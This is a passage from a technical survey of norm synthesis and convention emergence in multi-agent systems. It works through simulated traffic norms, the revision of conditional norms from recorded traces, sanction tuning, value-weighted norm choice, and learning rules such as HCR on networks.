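| **Left-hand car: give way to the right** | 0.7, 1 | 0.7, 1 |

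Each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Morales and colleagues calculate a norm's fitness by multiplying each payoff to a car with that norm by the probability of the combination, then adding the results for the left-hand and right-hand positions:

- never give way: (0 + 0) × 0.25 + (0 + 1) × 0.25 = 0.25
- give way to the right: (0.7 + 0.7) × 0.25 + (0 + 1) × 0.25 = 0.6

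The average fitness is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.425, so the new shares are:

- never give way: 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.425) = 0.4125
- give way to the right: 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.425) = 0.5875

After one generation, "give way to the right" has grown from 50% to 58.75% of the cars, and "never give way" has shrunk to 41.25%.

The two norms tie for the car on the right, since neither makes it stop. This causes a problem for the formal definition in the preprint, which requires a stable norm either to do strictly better than its rival in every position or to tie with it in every position and win on the second condition. "Give way to the right" does neither. The sensible solution is to add up the payoffs, since any car will sometimes be on the left and sometimes on the right. The next table does this for a single car when all the others give way to the right:

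| The car's norm | Reward on the left | Reward on the right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give way to the right | 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Always give way | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Never give way | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Give way to the left | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

No car gains by switching, so "give way to the right" is stable, and by symmetry so is "give way to the left". If a share x of the cars give way to the right and the rest to the left, the first group's total is 0.7 + x and the second group's is 1.7 − x. So a norm that more than half the cars follow will spread to the rest.

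The printed fitness formula has another flaw. It multiplies each payoff by the shares of both cars' norms, including the norm being scored, so a rare norm gets a low score just for being rare. If 10% of cars give way to the right and 90% never give way, the printed formula gives fitnesses of 0.08 and 0.09, so the better norm's share would shrink. The usual formula, which counts only the share of the other car's norm, gives 0.8 and 0.1. The flaw doesn't change which norm spreads in the worked example because both norms start with equal shares. The simulations may have used the usual formula, since Morales and colleagues report that a useful norm can spread from a single car.

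### What the simulated cars settled on

Morales and colleagues tested the system on two crossing roads in a 7 × 7 grid. After every 200 time steps, the system updated the norms' shares. Over 1,000 runs, it took an average of 54 of these rounds to settle. It found 64 games of four types:

| Situation | Games | Norms adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars meet and one has to stop | 12 | Give way to the right in 49% of cases, to the left in 51% |
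| Two cars meet at a blocked junction | 7 | Both stop in 100% |
| A car follows one that might stop (a "prevention game") | 40 | "Stop" or "go" (see below) |
| A car is behind another in a traffic jam | 5 | Stop in 100% |

The near-even split between left and right is to be expected, because the rewards don't favour either side. But it doesn't hold in every version of the experiment. In *Evolutionary Synthesis of Stable Normative Systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues ran 500 simulations in which cars broke norms 10% of the time. 67% of the simulations settled on one particular set of norms for giving way to the right, and 18% on one for giving way to the left. The researchers don't explain the imbalance.

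The preprint gives conflicting results for prevention games. In its text, cars adopted "stop" 90% of the time and "go" 10% of the time, but its table reverses these figures. The journal version, *Off-line synthesis of evolutionarily stable normative systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2018), supports the text, with "stop" winning 100% of the time. It found 89 games instead of 64, but had the same average of 54 rounds and the same 49/51 split. However, in a later experiment in the journal version, with the same rewards, "stop" won at most 91% of the time. These results show that "stop" usually wins, but not that it always does.

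"Go" could sometimes be the better choice because the car in front doesn't always stop. If it stops with probability p, and going when it stops causes a crash, a car that goes can expect a reward of 1 − p, compared with 0.7 for stopping. Going is better whenever p is below 0.3, so each car may be acting rationally even though some will crash.

The journal version also tests whether norms for different games can evolve separately. Its cars can go, stop or accelerate. In one experiment, they drove aggressively on the approach to the junction and more cautiously once they reached it. Cars that stopped at the junction were hit from behind, so the population adopted norms under which one of the two cars at the junction accelerates and gets through first. The cars behind ended up with no prohibitions. Evolving the junction norms without considering the cars behind would have produced "give way",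 which would have caused collisions as soon as those cars arrived.

A final experiment tested stability directly. All 100 cars started with the same set of norms. In each of 400 rounds, the system picked 10 cars at random and replaced about nine of each car's 89 norms. The original set prevailed in all 100 runs. This is a fairly weak test because each round changes the norm for any given game in only one car on average. About half the cars would have to switch from right to left before the others gained from switching too. A manufacturer that updated 60% of the cars overnight could therefore change the norm at once.

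### Drivers who care less about collisions

These results depend on how much the cars mind stopping. Morales and colleagues varied the reward for a safe stop from 0, which makes stopping as bad as crashing, to 1, which makes it as good as driving on. The figures below are from the journal version:

| Reward for stopping | Rounds to settle | Collisions avoided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 278 | 0% | No car gives way |
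| 0.1 to 0.3 | 185 to 269 | Up to 82% | Some games end up without a norm that prevents collisions |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | About 54 | Up to 93% | One car gives way at the junction |
| 1 | 237 | 100% | All cars give way and remain stopped forever |

In the junction game alone, even a reward of 0.1 would make "give way to the right" stable. If everyone else follows it, a car that also follows it gets 1.1 in total from one encounter on each side, while a car that never gives way gets 1. The simulated cars did worse, probably because a car that stops can still be hit from behind, which may cancel such a small gain.

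At both extremes, the norms are stable but the results are bad. When stopping is worth nothing, the cars settle on norms that prevent no collisions. When stopping is worth as much as driving on, the norms prevent all collisions, but no car reaches its destination.

### The limits of stability

A designer may also have to give up some of a norm's benefits to make agents keep it. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, analyses the norm of obeying a traffic light in the game of chicken. Each driver sees only their own light. In one example that fits this model, both drivers get 3 if they both stop and 0 if they both go. If only one goes, that driver gets 4 and the other 1.

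Suppose the lights never show green to both drivers, and show red to both a third of the time. If the drivers obey, their average payoff is about 2.67, and a driver who sees red can't gain by going. Showing red to both half the time would raise the average to 2.75, but a driver who sees red would then know that the other driver also has a red light with probability 2/3. Going would be worth 4 × 2/3 ≈ 2.67 and stopping only 3 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 ≈ 2.33, so this norm is unstable. More generally, suppose a crash is worth 0, stopping for a driver who goes is worth 1, and L is the extra payoff from going rather than stopping when the other driver stops. Then the lights can show red to both at most 1/(1 + 2L) of the time, so they can achieve less cooperation as L grows.

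According to a more optimistic argument in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, people will settle on efficient and fair conventions in the long run if they usually choose the best reply to what others do, but are sometimes slow to change or make mistakes. Mistakes help because they occasionally move a population away from a poor convention. This is somewhat reassuring for coordination games, but the move may take a very long time if half the population has to make the same mistake at once. The argument also doesn't extend to the shared network link, where flooding is the best reply to anything the other agent does.

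Morales and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that cars will adopt norms against collisions only if avoiding collisions is one of their goals. The system finds norms that serve the agents' own goals, so it can't make agents serve a designer's goal that they don't share. The researchers planned to add sanctions for this purpose.

Another limitation is that, in both the preprint and the journal version, cars always follow the norms they hold. This matters less than it might, because a car that always breaks "give way to the right" behaves like one whose norm is "never give way", and the system already tests these norms against each other. But the assumption excludes cars that break a norm only occasionally, for example when they are late or can tell that the other car is about to stop. The experiments also give every car the same rewards, so they don't show whether a norm that suits commuters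 would be stable among ambulances.

Finally, a central system assigns the norms and decides how many cars get each one. This is reasonable in a simulation, and the journal version presents the method as a tool for designing norms off-line. But in an open system nobody can reassign the norms in other people's cars, so the prediction depends on the assumption that their owners will copy whichever norms work best. Morales and colleagues suggest in the journal version that each car could instead run the process itself and adopt the norms it predicts will be stable. Each car would then have to detect conflicts, observe what other cars do and score the rival norms from its own encounters. They have not tested whether cars that did this separately would arrive at the same norms.

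## Fitting norms to recorded behaviour and to stated values

Letting cars settle on a stable norm works only for goals the cars share. A city that wants cleaner air, or a community that cares about fairness, has to search for norms that meet its own standard. That standard can be a record of past behaviour with each run labelled good or bad, or a set of moral values ranked by importance.

### Finding a norm that separates good runs from bad

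Some objectives make poor norms because agents don't fully control whether they are met. For example, forbidding drivers to crash is little use, because crashes also depend on the weather and on other drivers. A city has to forbid something drivers control, such as speeding, and hope that this makes crashes rarer. *The Complexity of Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) studies how to find such a norm from recorded behaviour.

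Each recording, or trace, is a finite sequence of states, and each state lists the facts that hold at that moment. A conditional norm has the form (φ_C, Z(φ_Z), φ_D). The condition φ_C switches the norm on, the deadline φ_D switches it off, and Z makes φ_Z either prohibited or obligatory in between. A trace breaks a prohibition if φ_C holds in some state, φ_Z holds in the same state or a later one, and the deadline does not occur between the two. It breaks an obligation if φ_C holds and the deadline arrives without φ_Z having held at any point. Such norms can regulate behaviour over time, whereas BASE's norms forbid one action in one situation.

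The task is to find a norm that every bad trace breaks and no good trace breaks. In Dell'Anna and colleagues' example, lorries sometimes crash at the bottom of a steep street with a blind corner. Here are four of the five traces, where "fast" means above 15 mph:

| Trace | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A lorry drives slowly down the hill and leaves it | Good |
| 2 | A car approaches slowly, then drives fast on the hill | Good |
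| 3 | A lorry drives fast on another road | Good |
| 4 | A lorry starts down the hill slowly, speeds up, then leaves it | Bad |

Only the most specific of four possible speed limits classifies all the traces correctly:

| Who may not exceed 15 mph | Good traces that break the norm | Traces classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All vehicles everywhere | 2 and 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Lorries everywhere | 3 | 3 of 4 |
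| All vehicles on the hill | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Lorries on the hill | None | 4 of 4 |

Written in full, this norm is (lorry on the hill, prohibited(lorry on the hill above 15 mph), off the hill). Repeating "on the hill" in the prohibition is useful because the deadline prevents a violation only if it comes before the prohibited state. Without the repetition, a lorry that stayed below 15 mph on the hill would break the norm if it was above 15 mph in the first state after leaving it.

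Sometimes no norm fits the traces. Suppose a car is waiting at a junction in state s₁, and the trace (s₁, s₂, s₃) is good but (s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃) is bad because the longer wait causes a jam. No conditional norm separates these traces, since it can't depend on how long a state lasts. The designer would have to add a fact such as "has already waited one step" to the state descriptions.

### Why exact synthesis and revision are hard

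Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that finding a norm that fits all the traces is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a program can quickly check a proposed norm against every trace. To show that it is as hard as 3-SAT, they turn a list of clauses into traces that run from a state s to a state t. For a prohibition, the construction works as follows:

- A bad trace (s, t) makes s the condition and t the prohibited state. Good traces containing only s or only t rule out other explanations.
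- Each variable x gets two states, "x true" and "x false". A good trace passes through both on its way from s to t, so at least one of them must be a deadline.
- A bad trace goes from s through "x false" to t, and then from s through "x true" to t. It must break the norm on one of these two legs, so at most one of the two states can be a deadline.
- The clause "x or y or not-z" becomes a good trace from s through "x true", "y true" and "z false" to t. At least one of these three must be a deadline.

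Therefore, the deadlines of any norm that fits give each variable one truth value and make every clause true. The proof for obligations is similar, with the obligatory state in place of the deadline.

Finding a set of norms that fits is also NP-complete. If any set fits, then so does one with no more norms than there are bad traces, because ruling out each bad trace takes only one norm. But a set that large may be little more than a list of the recorded bad traces, which is neither compact nor much use against new ones.

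If people already know and accept a norm, the designer may prefer to change it as little as possible. The minimal revision problem is to decide whether some norm within distance m of the existing one classifies every trace correctly. One way to measure distance is to count the alternatives (the terms joined by "or") that the designer adds to or removes from the norm's three parts. Suppose the existing norm is (on the hill, prohibited(above 15 mph), off the hill), which wrongly classifies the car in trace 2 as a violator. Replacing the condition "on the hill" with "lorry on the hill" removes one term and adds another, so the distance is 2. No single addition or removal would work. Minimal revision is NP-complete too, because it becomes synthesis when m is large enough to allow any norm.

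### Accepting a norm that is mostly right

In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) look only for a norm that fits better than the current one, because a perfect fit is hard to find and may not exist. Their program, DDNR, uses facts from the traces to narrow parts of the norm (by adding "and") or broaden them (by adding "or"). Narrowing the condition weakens the norm, for example, while narrowing the deadline strengthens it because the norm then expires less often. DDNR chooses the candidate with the highest accuracy, the share of traces that the norm classifies correctly. A cap on the number of candidates keeps the running time polynomial.

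They tested DDNR on a simulated 10-kilometre stretch of highway where a quarter of the vehicles ignored the norms. Each of 100 simulations applied a random speed norm to 1,500 journeys. A journey was good if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions never reached 100 grams per second. The average accuracy was:

| Journeys used to measure accuracy | Original norm | Revised norm |
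|---|---|---|
| Those used for the revision | 54% | 78% |
| Others recorded under the same original norm | 53% | 78% |
| New journeys with no norm in force | 50% | 59% |

The original norms were a weak baseline, because about 52.5% of the journeys were good and a norm that nobody broke would have scored about as well as they did. The last row shows that most of the improvement disappeared when driving conditions changed. This is the most informative result, because a revised norm will also change how people drive.

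A revised norm can also classify journeys accurately and still be a bad remedy. In one simulation, accuracy rose by 88 percentage points. Few vehicles had broken the original norm, so the revised norm must have classified most of the recorded journeys as violations. If a very low speed limit has caused a jam, every journey is bad even though every driver obeys the limit. DDNR can then only make the norm stricter, although the city should raise the limit. Dell'Anna and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest recording journeys under several norms, and under none. Their experiments do not test whether enforcing the revised norms made traffic faster or cleaner.

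The labels come from an outside person or program, and DDNR treats them as correct. This is reasonable for travel times and emissions, which are properties of a single journey, but a traffic jam is a property of the whole road. Dell'Anna and colleagues reply that the same behaviour can carry different labels on different occasions. If ten lorries behave identically and only one is in a jam, a norm against that behaviour classifies one trace correctly and nine wrongly, so DDNR will tend to reject it. They have not tested this, and such variation wouldn't correct a consistent bias. If the evaluator marked every lorry's journey as bad, a ban on lorries would look highly accurate.

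Accuracy also weights a crash that the norm fails to forbid the same as a harmless trip that it forbids. The designer can use a measure that weights them differently, but must then decide how much liberality to give up for effectiveness.

### Changing the fine instead of the rule

A norm may also fail because its sanction is wrong. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) therefore adds a sanction as the fourth part of a conditional norm. In *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019) keep the speed limit on a simulated ring road fixed and adjust the fine. The city's objectives are short trips and few halted cars. A Bayesian network, which models how the probability of one event depends on others, learns from the traffic how often these objectives are met when drivers obey the limit and when they break it.

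Suppose that the city meets its objectives 80% of the time when drivers obey and 40% of the time when they don't, and that the violation rate is 50%. The overall success rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If the city wants 0.7, the violation rate has to change by

(0.7 − 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.8) = −0.25

In one version of the experiment, a quarter of the drivers are cautious, and the rest form three equal groups that will pay at most 0, 1 or 2 to drive fast. With a fine of 1, two groups, or 50% of all drivers, have a reason to speed. This share must fall to 25%, so the system raises the fine to 2, which leaves only one group with a reason to speed.

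The experiment had four possible fines for each of four traffic conditions, or 256 combinations. This strategy found a good combination in about 5 steps on average. A simpler strategy, which learned only whether to raise or lower the fine, took about 15, and three searches that ignored the traffic data took between 31 and 209.

A higher fine was not always better. When most drivers were cautious and the limit was 3 metres per second, the best fines left some drivers breaking it. With light traffic and an obstacle on the road, the best violation rate was between 9 and 17%. The limit was probably too low in this case, and raising it would have been more direct. The method also assumes that the city knows what each group of drivers would pay. Drivers who expected their answers to affect the fine would have a reason to understate what they would pay.

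### Changes that agents ask for

The systems described so far revise norms to serve the objectives of whoever runs them. Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis*, let the agents ask for changes while the system runs:

1. An agent that meets a problem reports what it did, what happened and what it expected to happen. The report goes to a "synthesiser", an agent that looks after a group of others.
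2. The synthesiser turns up to seven states around the action into examples of what should and shouldn't hold. A symbolic learning program, XHAIL, searches for changes to the rules that fit these examples.
3. The other synthesisers check whether their own agents could still perform the action under the new rules, and vote.
4. If a majority agrees, an agent called the Oracle compares the proposal with a list of unacceptable revisions and makes the final decision.

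In the test case, eight agents tried to visit two rooms under rules that the researchers had deliberately made faulty. Each experiment had eight runs:

| Fault | Repair | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent to enter a room gets a penalty | Delete the rule | 6 |
| No rule records that an agent who enters is in the room | Add the rule | 5 |
| A room's capacity limit applies even during a meeting | Add an exception for meetings | 8 |
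| The first-arrival penalty again, plus a rule with an impossible condition | Delete the penalty and the condition | 8 |

The failures happened because each synthesiser had information only about its own agents' actions. In two runs XHAIL had too few examples to find a repair, and in three the researchers had to stop the simulation by hand because some searches never finished. Missing information also led to some proposals to abolish the capacity limit, and the Oracle rejected them.

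The Oracle's list was therefore an important safeguard. The vote was a weaker one because, with two synthesisers, there was only one other vote. The researchers also marked by hand which rules XHAIL could change. The experiments show that the system can repair known faults, but they don't test agents that ask for changes at others' expense. All the agents were obedient and assumed any problem was the fault of the rules. Morris-Martin and colleagues suggest that a more advanced learning agent or a higher institution could write the Oracle's list, and that a human could oversee the process.

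### Choosing norms for the values they promote

In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) choose from a list of candidate norms based on how far each norm promotes each moral value and which values the society prefers. These values supply reasons for the choice, whereas labels on past behaviour don't include the reasons one run is better than another. The method also accounts for relationships between norms, since some are inconsistent with each other. The choice is written as a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to constraints, so that existing solvers can find the best set of norms.

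A simplified example with invented scores shows how such a choice works. A town cares about safety and mobility, and can adopt at most one of two speed limits:

| Norm | Safety | Mobility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h limit | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 40 km/h limit | 0.5 | 0 |
| Give way to buses | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If safety has weight w and mobility has weight 1 − w, each norm contributes

w × safety + (1 − w) × mobility

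With w = 0.6, the three norms contribute 0.34, 0.30 and 0.30, so the town chooses the 20 km/h limit and the rule about buses. With w = 0.4, they contribute 0.06, 0.20 and 0.40, and the 40 km/h limit wins. The choice changes at w ≈ 0.56. Ranking safety above mobility is therefore not enough to determine the speed limit, because weights of 0.51 and 0.9 both fit that ranking but lead to different limits.

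The town could avoid weights by giving safety absolute priority, but it would then accept any loss of mobility for the slightest gain in safety. *Value-aligned AI*, by Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, describes quantitative and qualitative methods for choosing norms, but somebody has to supply the judgements for either kind. Serramia and colleagues (2023) draw on the ethics literature to define one function that relates actions to values and another that relates norms to values. Their case study uses the European Values Study, a large survey of what Europeans care about. A survey is a better source than a designer's own opinion, but someone must still combine answers that disagree, and the resulting ranking may suit the majority at a minority's expense.

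Designers can also fix the form of a norm and search for the best number to use in it, such as a tax rate. The result again depends on which values they include. Suppose two agents earn 10 and 30, and a norm taxes both at rate t and shares the revenue equally. They end up with 10 + 10t and 30 − 10t. If equality is the only value, the best rate is t = 1, which gives each agent 20. If a tax that high made both agents stop working, each would have nothing, but equality alone would rate that outcome just as highly.

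### Fairness to the worst-off

One response to the problem of minorities is to judge a norm by its outcome for the worst-off agent. This is the maximin rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Suppose ten cars are on a main road and one is on a side road. If the main road has priority, its cars don't wait and the other car waits 60 seconds. If the roads take turns, each of the 11 cars waits 10 seconds. Priority gives the lower total wait (60 seconds instead of 110), but taking turns is better under maximin because the longest wait is 10 seconds instead of 60.

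In *Elessar*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) built agents that combine several users' value preferences before acting. In simulations based on a survey of users' values and attitudes, the agents' behaviour was fair in Rawls's sense and gave users a satisfactory social experience. These results held across societies of different sizes and connection patterns. However, Elessar's agents choose actions rather than norms, so this is only indirect evidence that a society could use the same standard to choose its norms.

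Maximin also ignores how much everyone else loses. At the junction, it would still favour taking turns if every car had to wait 59 seconds, even though the total wait would rise from 60 seconds to 649.

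## Conventions that emerge from repeated interaction

To fit norms to records or values, somebody has to know the agents' options in advance. *On the emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997) describes a case in which nobody does. Robots have worked in a factory for five years when a batch of new parts arrives. To assemble them, each robot needs one of two attachment widgets that came out after the robots were built. Either widget works, but two robots that use different ones face a high conversion cost when they join their parts. The designer could not have told the robots which widget to choose, but could have given them a general rule for learning from experience. If this rule leads all the robots to the same widget, a norm has emerged, meaning a behaviour that most agents share.

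### Switching to the action that has earned more

In Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, two of n agents meet at random at each step and play a game with two actions. In the coordination game, both get 1 if they choose the same action and −1 if they don't. Under the highest cumulative reward (HCR) rule, an agent switches actions if the other action has earned it a higher total than its current one over the last m steps. The rule uses only the agent's own actions and payoffs, so the agent doesn't need to see what its partners do or know who they are.

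Suppose robot A uses widget X, robots B and C use widget Y, and none of them has any history:

| Encounter | Payoff to each | Totals afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (X) meets B (Y) | −1 | A: X −1, Y 0. B: X 0, Y −1 | Both switch |
| A (Y) meets C (Y) | 1 | A: X −1, Y 1. C: X 0, Y 1 | No change |
| B (X) meets C (Y) | −1 | B: X −1, Y −1. C: X 0, Y 0 | No change, since both have ties |
| A (Y) meets B (X) | −1 | A: X −1, Y 0. B: X −2, Y −1 | B switches |

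All three robots now use Y. From here on every encounter adds to Y's total, so none of them will switch again.

In this game, a robot following HCR copies the majority of the partners it has met. When a robot using X meets one using Y, it loses a point on X, which changes the difference between its two totals as much as gaining a point on Y would. B's partners used X once and Y twice, so B ended up with Y.

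### When agreement is certain, and how long it takes

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that HCR leads to a convention in a class of symmetric two-player, two-action games. No payoff may be zero. At least one action must give both agents a positive payoff when they both choose it, and if both actions do, these payoffs must be equal. When the agents choose different actions, at least one of them must get a negative payoff. The proof also assumes that every agent uses HCR, that n is greater than 4, and that the memory m is finite but larger than n and much larger than the payoffs.

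Under these conditions, for any ε > 0 there is a number of steps M after which the agents have reached a convention with probability above 1 − ε, whatever actions they started with. Once they reach a convention, they never leave it, and it gives each agent at least the payoff that agent could have guaranteed itself at the start.

The proof relies on a sequence of meetings that leads all the agents to the same action. In the coordination game, two agents with the same action meet repeatedly until all the others have forgotten their past. One of the two then meets each of the others in turn, returning to its partner between meetings, and any agent that holds the other action switches. This sequence is very unlikely, but its probability is never zero, so it will eventually happen if the agents keep meeting. The theorem therefore guarantees agreement, though not quickly, because the proof's bound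 on the waiting time grows exponentially.

They also prove that, if every agent may start with either action, a rule based only on an agent's own history needs at least on the order of n log n steps to produce a convention reliably. An agent that has never met anyone has had no reason to change its action, and random pairing takes time to reach everyone. After t encounters, about n × e^(−2t/n) agents have not yet had one. This number falls below one at t = (n/2) ln n, which is about 230 encounters for 100 agents and 3,450 for 1,000.

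### Cooperation in theory and in practice

The theorem also covers Shoham and Tennenholtz's version of the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −3, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −3 | −2, −2 |

When two defectors with no history meet, each loses 2. Cooperation, which they haven't tried, has a total of 0, so both switch to it. Two cooperators gain 1 each and keep cooperating, even though either could gain more by defecting, because HCR agents never test an alternative while they are doing well. A population of cooperators therefore lasts, while a population of defectors does not. Cooperation still isn't stable in the sense used for social laws, and an agent from another designer could exploit it.

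The result also depends on where the payoffs lie relative to zero. In the earlier example of the shared network link, two agents that flood it get 1 each. If all agents start by flooding, they have no reason to stop under HCR, since their total payoff from flooding is always positive. Subtracting 2 from every payoff leaves the incentives unchanged, but mutual flooding now gives each agent -1, and the theorem guarantees that the agents will end up restraining their traffic. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledge this dependence and suggest that agents could measure payoffs against their average so far.

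In simulations, HCR produced cooperation so slowly that it was judged useless for most practical purposes. The case where agents remember only their latest encounter helps explain why. HCR then becomes a strategy called Pavlov, which keeps an action after a gain and switches after a loss. When a cooperator meets a defector, both defect next time, and when two defectors meet, both cooperate next time. If a share d of the agents defect and pairs meet at random, an encounter adds one defector with probability 2d(1 − d) and removes two with probability d². These effects balance at d = 1/2, so the population stays near an even split and reaches full cooperation only after a very unlikely run of meetings.

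*Convergence of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* proves that the time Pavlov agents need to reach full cooperation grows exponentially with the number of agents, n, when any two can meet, but only as n log n when they stand in a ring and meet only their neighbours. On a ring, a defector soon runs out of cooperators to convert and meets other defectors. Because agents that always defect can exploit Pavlov, *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on a Cycle* (Dyer and Mohanaraj, 2011) studies a modified version with adjustable forgiveness. On a ring, very forgiving agents still reached cooperation in time of order n log n, but unforgiving ones took exponentially long.

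### Why forgetting can help

In the coordination game, by contrast, HCR came close to the lower bound. Shoham and Tennenholtz ran sets of 4,000 trials with 100 agents that started with random actions. They found that longer delays between updates always slowed agreement. They had expected a moderate delay to work best, because agents that update immediately may react to too little information.

The results for memory were more surprising. Each trial in these tests lasted 800 encounters and succeeded if more than 85% of the agents were using the same action at the end. Agents that remembered everything succeeded in 3,010 trials (75%). Erasing their memories at regular intervals reduced the number of successes, and more frequent erasure reduced it further. But when each agent erased its own memory only after switching actions, the number rose to 3,298 (82%).

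Old memories can mislead an agent because many of the partners it remembers have since switched. Regular erasure removes these memories but also discards recent ones that are still useful. Remembering only the latest encounters worked better. With n agents, the best window was between 2n and 3n encounters, and with a window of 3n all the agents agreed in fewer than 3n log n encounters. For 100 agents, that window covers 300 encounters, and an average agent takes part in six of them. Forgetting also helped when agents updated less than about once every 100 encounters, when starting afresh after each update worked better than using the whole history.

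Agreement became gradually harder as the number of options grew. In a version where agents copied the action they had seen most often, the number of options had to more than quadruple before the number of successes halved. This decline is a small problem when agents choose between a few options, but a larger one when they need a shared vocabulary, because there are 10¹⁰ ways to assign one of ten words to each of ten concepts.

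Wang, Lu and colleagues (2018) split this problem up in *Efficient Convention Emergence through Decoupled Reinforcement Social Learning with Teacher-Student Mechanism*. Their agents estimate how well each word works for each concept (100 estimates in this example) and avoid words they have already used for other concepts. These agents reached better vocabularies than agents using earlier methods, and did so faster. But in one version, agents also had to see their neighbours' estimates, which a designer can't easily require in an open system.

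### Learning from changing partners

HCR adds up past payoffs and never experiments, whereas reinforcement learners estimate the value of each action and occasionally try one at random. *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (Sen and Airiau, 2007) studied whether such agents could develop norms by learning from their encounters with one another. *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies* (Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, 2008) distinguishes this "social learning" from repeated play against the same opponent. An agent that always faces the same opponent can adapt to that opponent's habits, but an agent whose partners change has to learn what works across a population that is also learning.

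In Sen and Airiau's main example, cars that met at a junction learned to consistently follow one of two give-way norms. According to Morris-Martin and colleagues, Sen and Airiau also found that norms with equal payoffs emerged equally often, that norms took longer to emerge when agents had more actions to choose from, and that a few agents with a fixed strategy could influence which norm emerged.

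*Modeling the Emergence and Convergence of Norms* (Brooks, Iba and Sen, 2011) analyzes mathematically how a population of simple learners settles on which side of the road to drive. Each driver keeps right with probability p and left otherwise. After two drivers meet, each becomes slightly more likely to repeat its choice if they matched, and slightly less likely if they didn't. When they choose differently, one driver's p rises and the other's falls by the same amount, so the average doesn't change. If p averages 0.6, both keep right in about 36% of encounters and both keep left in about 16%, so the average tends to rise. At an average of 0.5, the two kinds of match are equally likely, and agreement takes longest. Brooks and colleagues prove that even then, everyone always ends up on the same side.

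The learners in Zschache (2017), *The Explanation of Social Conventions by Melioration Learning*, see only their own rewards, not the other agents' choices or the payoff table. They choose the action with the highest average reward so far, except that 10% of the time they choose at random. In simulations, they reached conventions, though not always the most rewarding ones. Suppose two agents each get 10 if both use a fast communication protocol and 8 if both use a slow one. If they choose differently, the agent using the fast protocol gets 0 and the other gets 6. With a partner that is equally likely to use either, an agent averages 5 with the fast protocol and 7 with the slow one. Zschache finds that groups tend to settle on the safer option, here the slow protocol, although everyone would get more if they all used the fast one.

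### Networks and local sub-conventions

Most agents don't meet partners from the whole population, so researchers restrict encounters to the links of a network. A lattice links agents only to those nearby. A small-world network adds a few long-distance links. In a scale-free network, a few hubs have very many links, while many agents have few. Kittock in 1993, and later Delgado and colleagues, studied how agents that choose actions based on their past payoffs coordinate on such networks.

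*Topology and memory effect on convention emergence* (Villatoro, Sen and Sabater-Mir, 2009) compares several networks using reinforcement learners with an unusual reward. When two agents meet, the simulation combines their recent actions and finds which action is more common. An agent that has just chosen that action gets a reward equal to its share of the times the two agents chose it, while an agent that has just chosen the other action gets nothing. For example, if one agent remembers four As and one B and the other remembers two As and three Bs, A leads by six to four. The first agent gets 4/6 for playing A and the second gets 2/6.

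On a ring-shaped lattice, agents reached agreement sooner when each had more neighbours, until the neighbourhood reached about 30% of the population. Larger neighbourhoods shorten the paths between agents. In a ring of 100 agents, the farthest two are 50 links apart if each agent has two neighbours, but only four links apart if each has 30. Adding more links can shorten the paths only slightly. But Morris-Martin and colleagues cite experiments on a grid in which smaller neighbourhoods led to faster agreement, and one learning method for which the network made no difference.

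Longer memories slowed agreement, as they had for Shoham and Tennenholtz's agents. Villatoro and colleagues attribute this to smaller rewards, but under their formula two agents with identical histories each get a reward of 1/2, however long their memories are. A more likely reason is that, with a long memory, actions an agent has already given up still count.

Sometimes the population never agreed, because groups of agents settled on different sub-conventions. This happened in scale-free networks and in networks where several linked hubs each have their own followers. Suppose hub 1 and its three followers use A, hub 2 and its three followers use B, and each follower is linked only to its own hub. At each step, every agent picks one neighbour to meet, so hub 1 averages 3.75 encounters with its followers and 0.5 with hub 2. Its followers therefore keep reinforcing A. When the hubs do meet,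 their combined histories are tied, so the simulation chooses the "majority" action at random.

In these networks, sub-conventions persisted when both agents learned from each encounter, but were easier to break when only the agent that had picked the partner learned. Under the second rule, hub 1 in the example learns from 0.75 encounters with followers per step and 0.25 with hub 2, a ratio of 3 to 1 instead of 7.5 to 1. Learning from fewer encounters can therefore help a sparse network agree, although it slows agreement when any two agents can meet.

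As a remedy, Villatoro and colleagues multiplied each reward by the number of links the partner had. A meeting with hub 2 then counts four times as much as one with a follower. If only the agent that picks its partner learns, hub 2's weight is 0.25 × 4 = 1, against 0.75 for the followers. If both learn, it is 0.5 × 4 = 2, against 3.75. This rough calculation fits the results for linked hubs, where the remedy sped up agreement when one agent learned but left sub-conventions in place when both did. In scale-free networks it helped in both cases, probably because some hubs there have many more links than others and can get them to switch conventions.

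The remedy requires agents to know how well connected their partners are, and it gives hubs more influence whether or not their convention is good. Villatoro and colleagues later proposed that agents should learn to recognise when they are in a self-reinforcing group and try to get out of it. This may not always be worth the effort, because if only one encounter in a hundred is between groups, two local conventions cause a mismatch in at most 1% of encounters.

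### Movement, memory and changing an old convention

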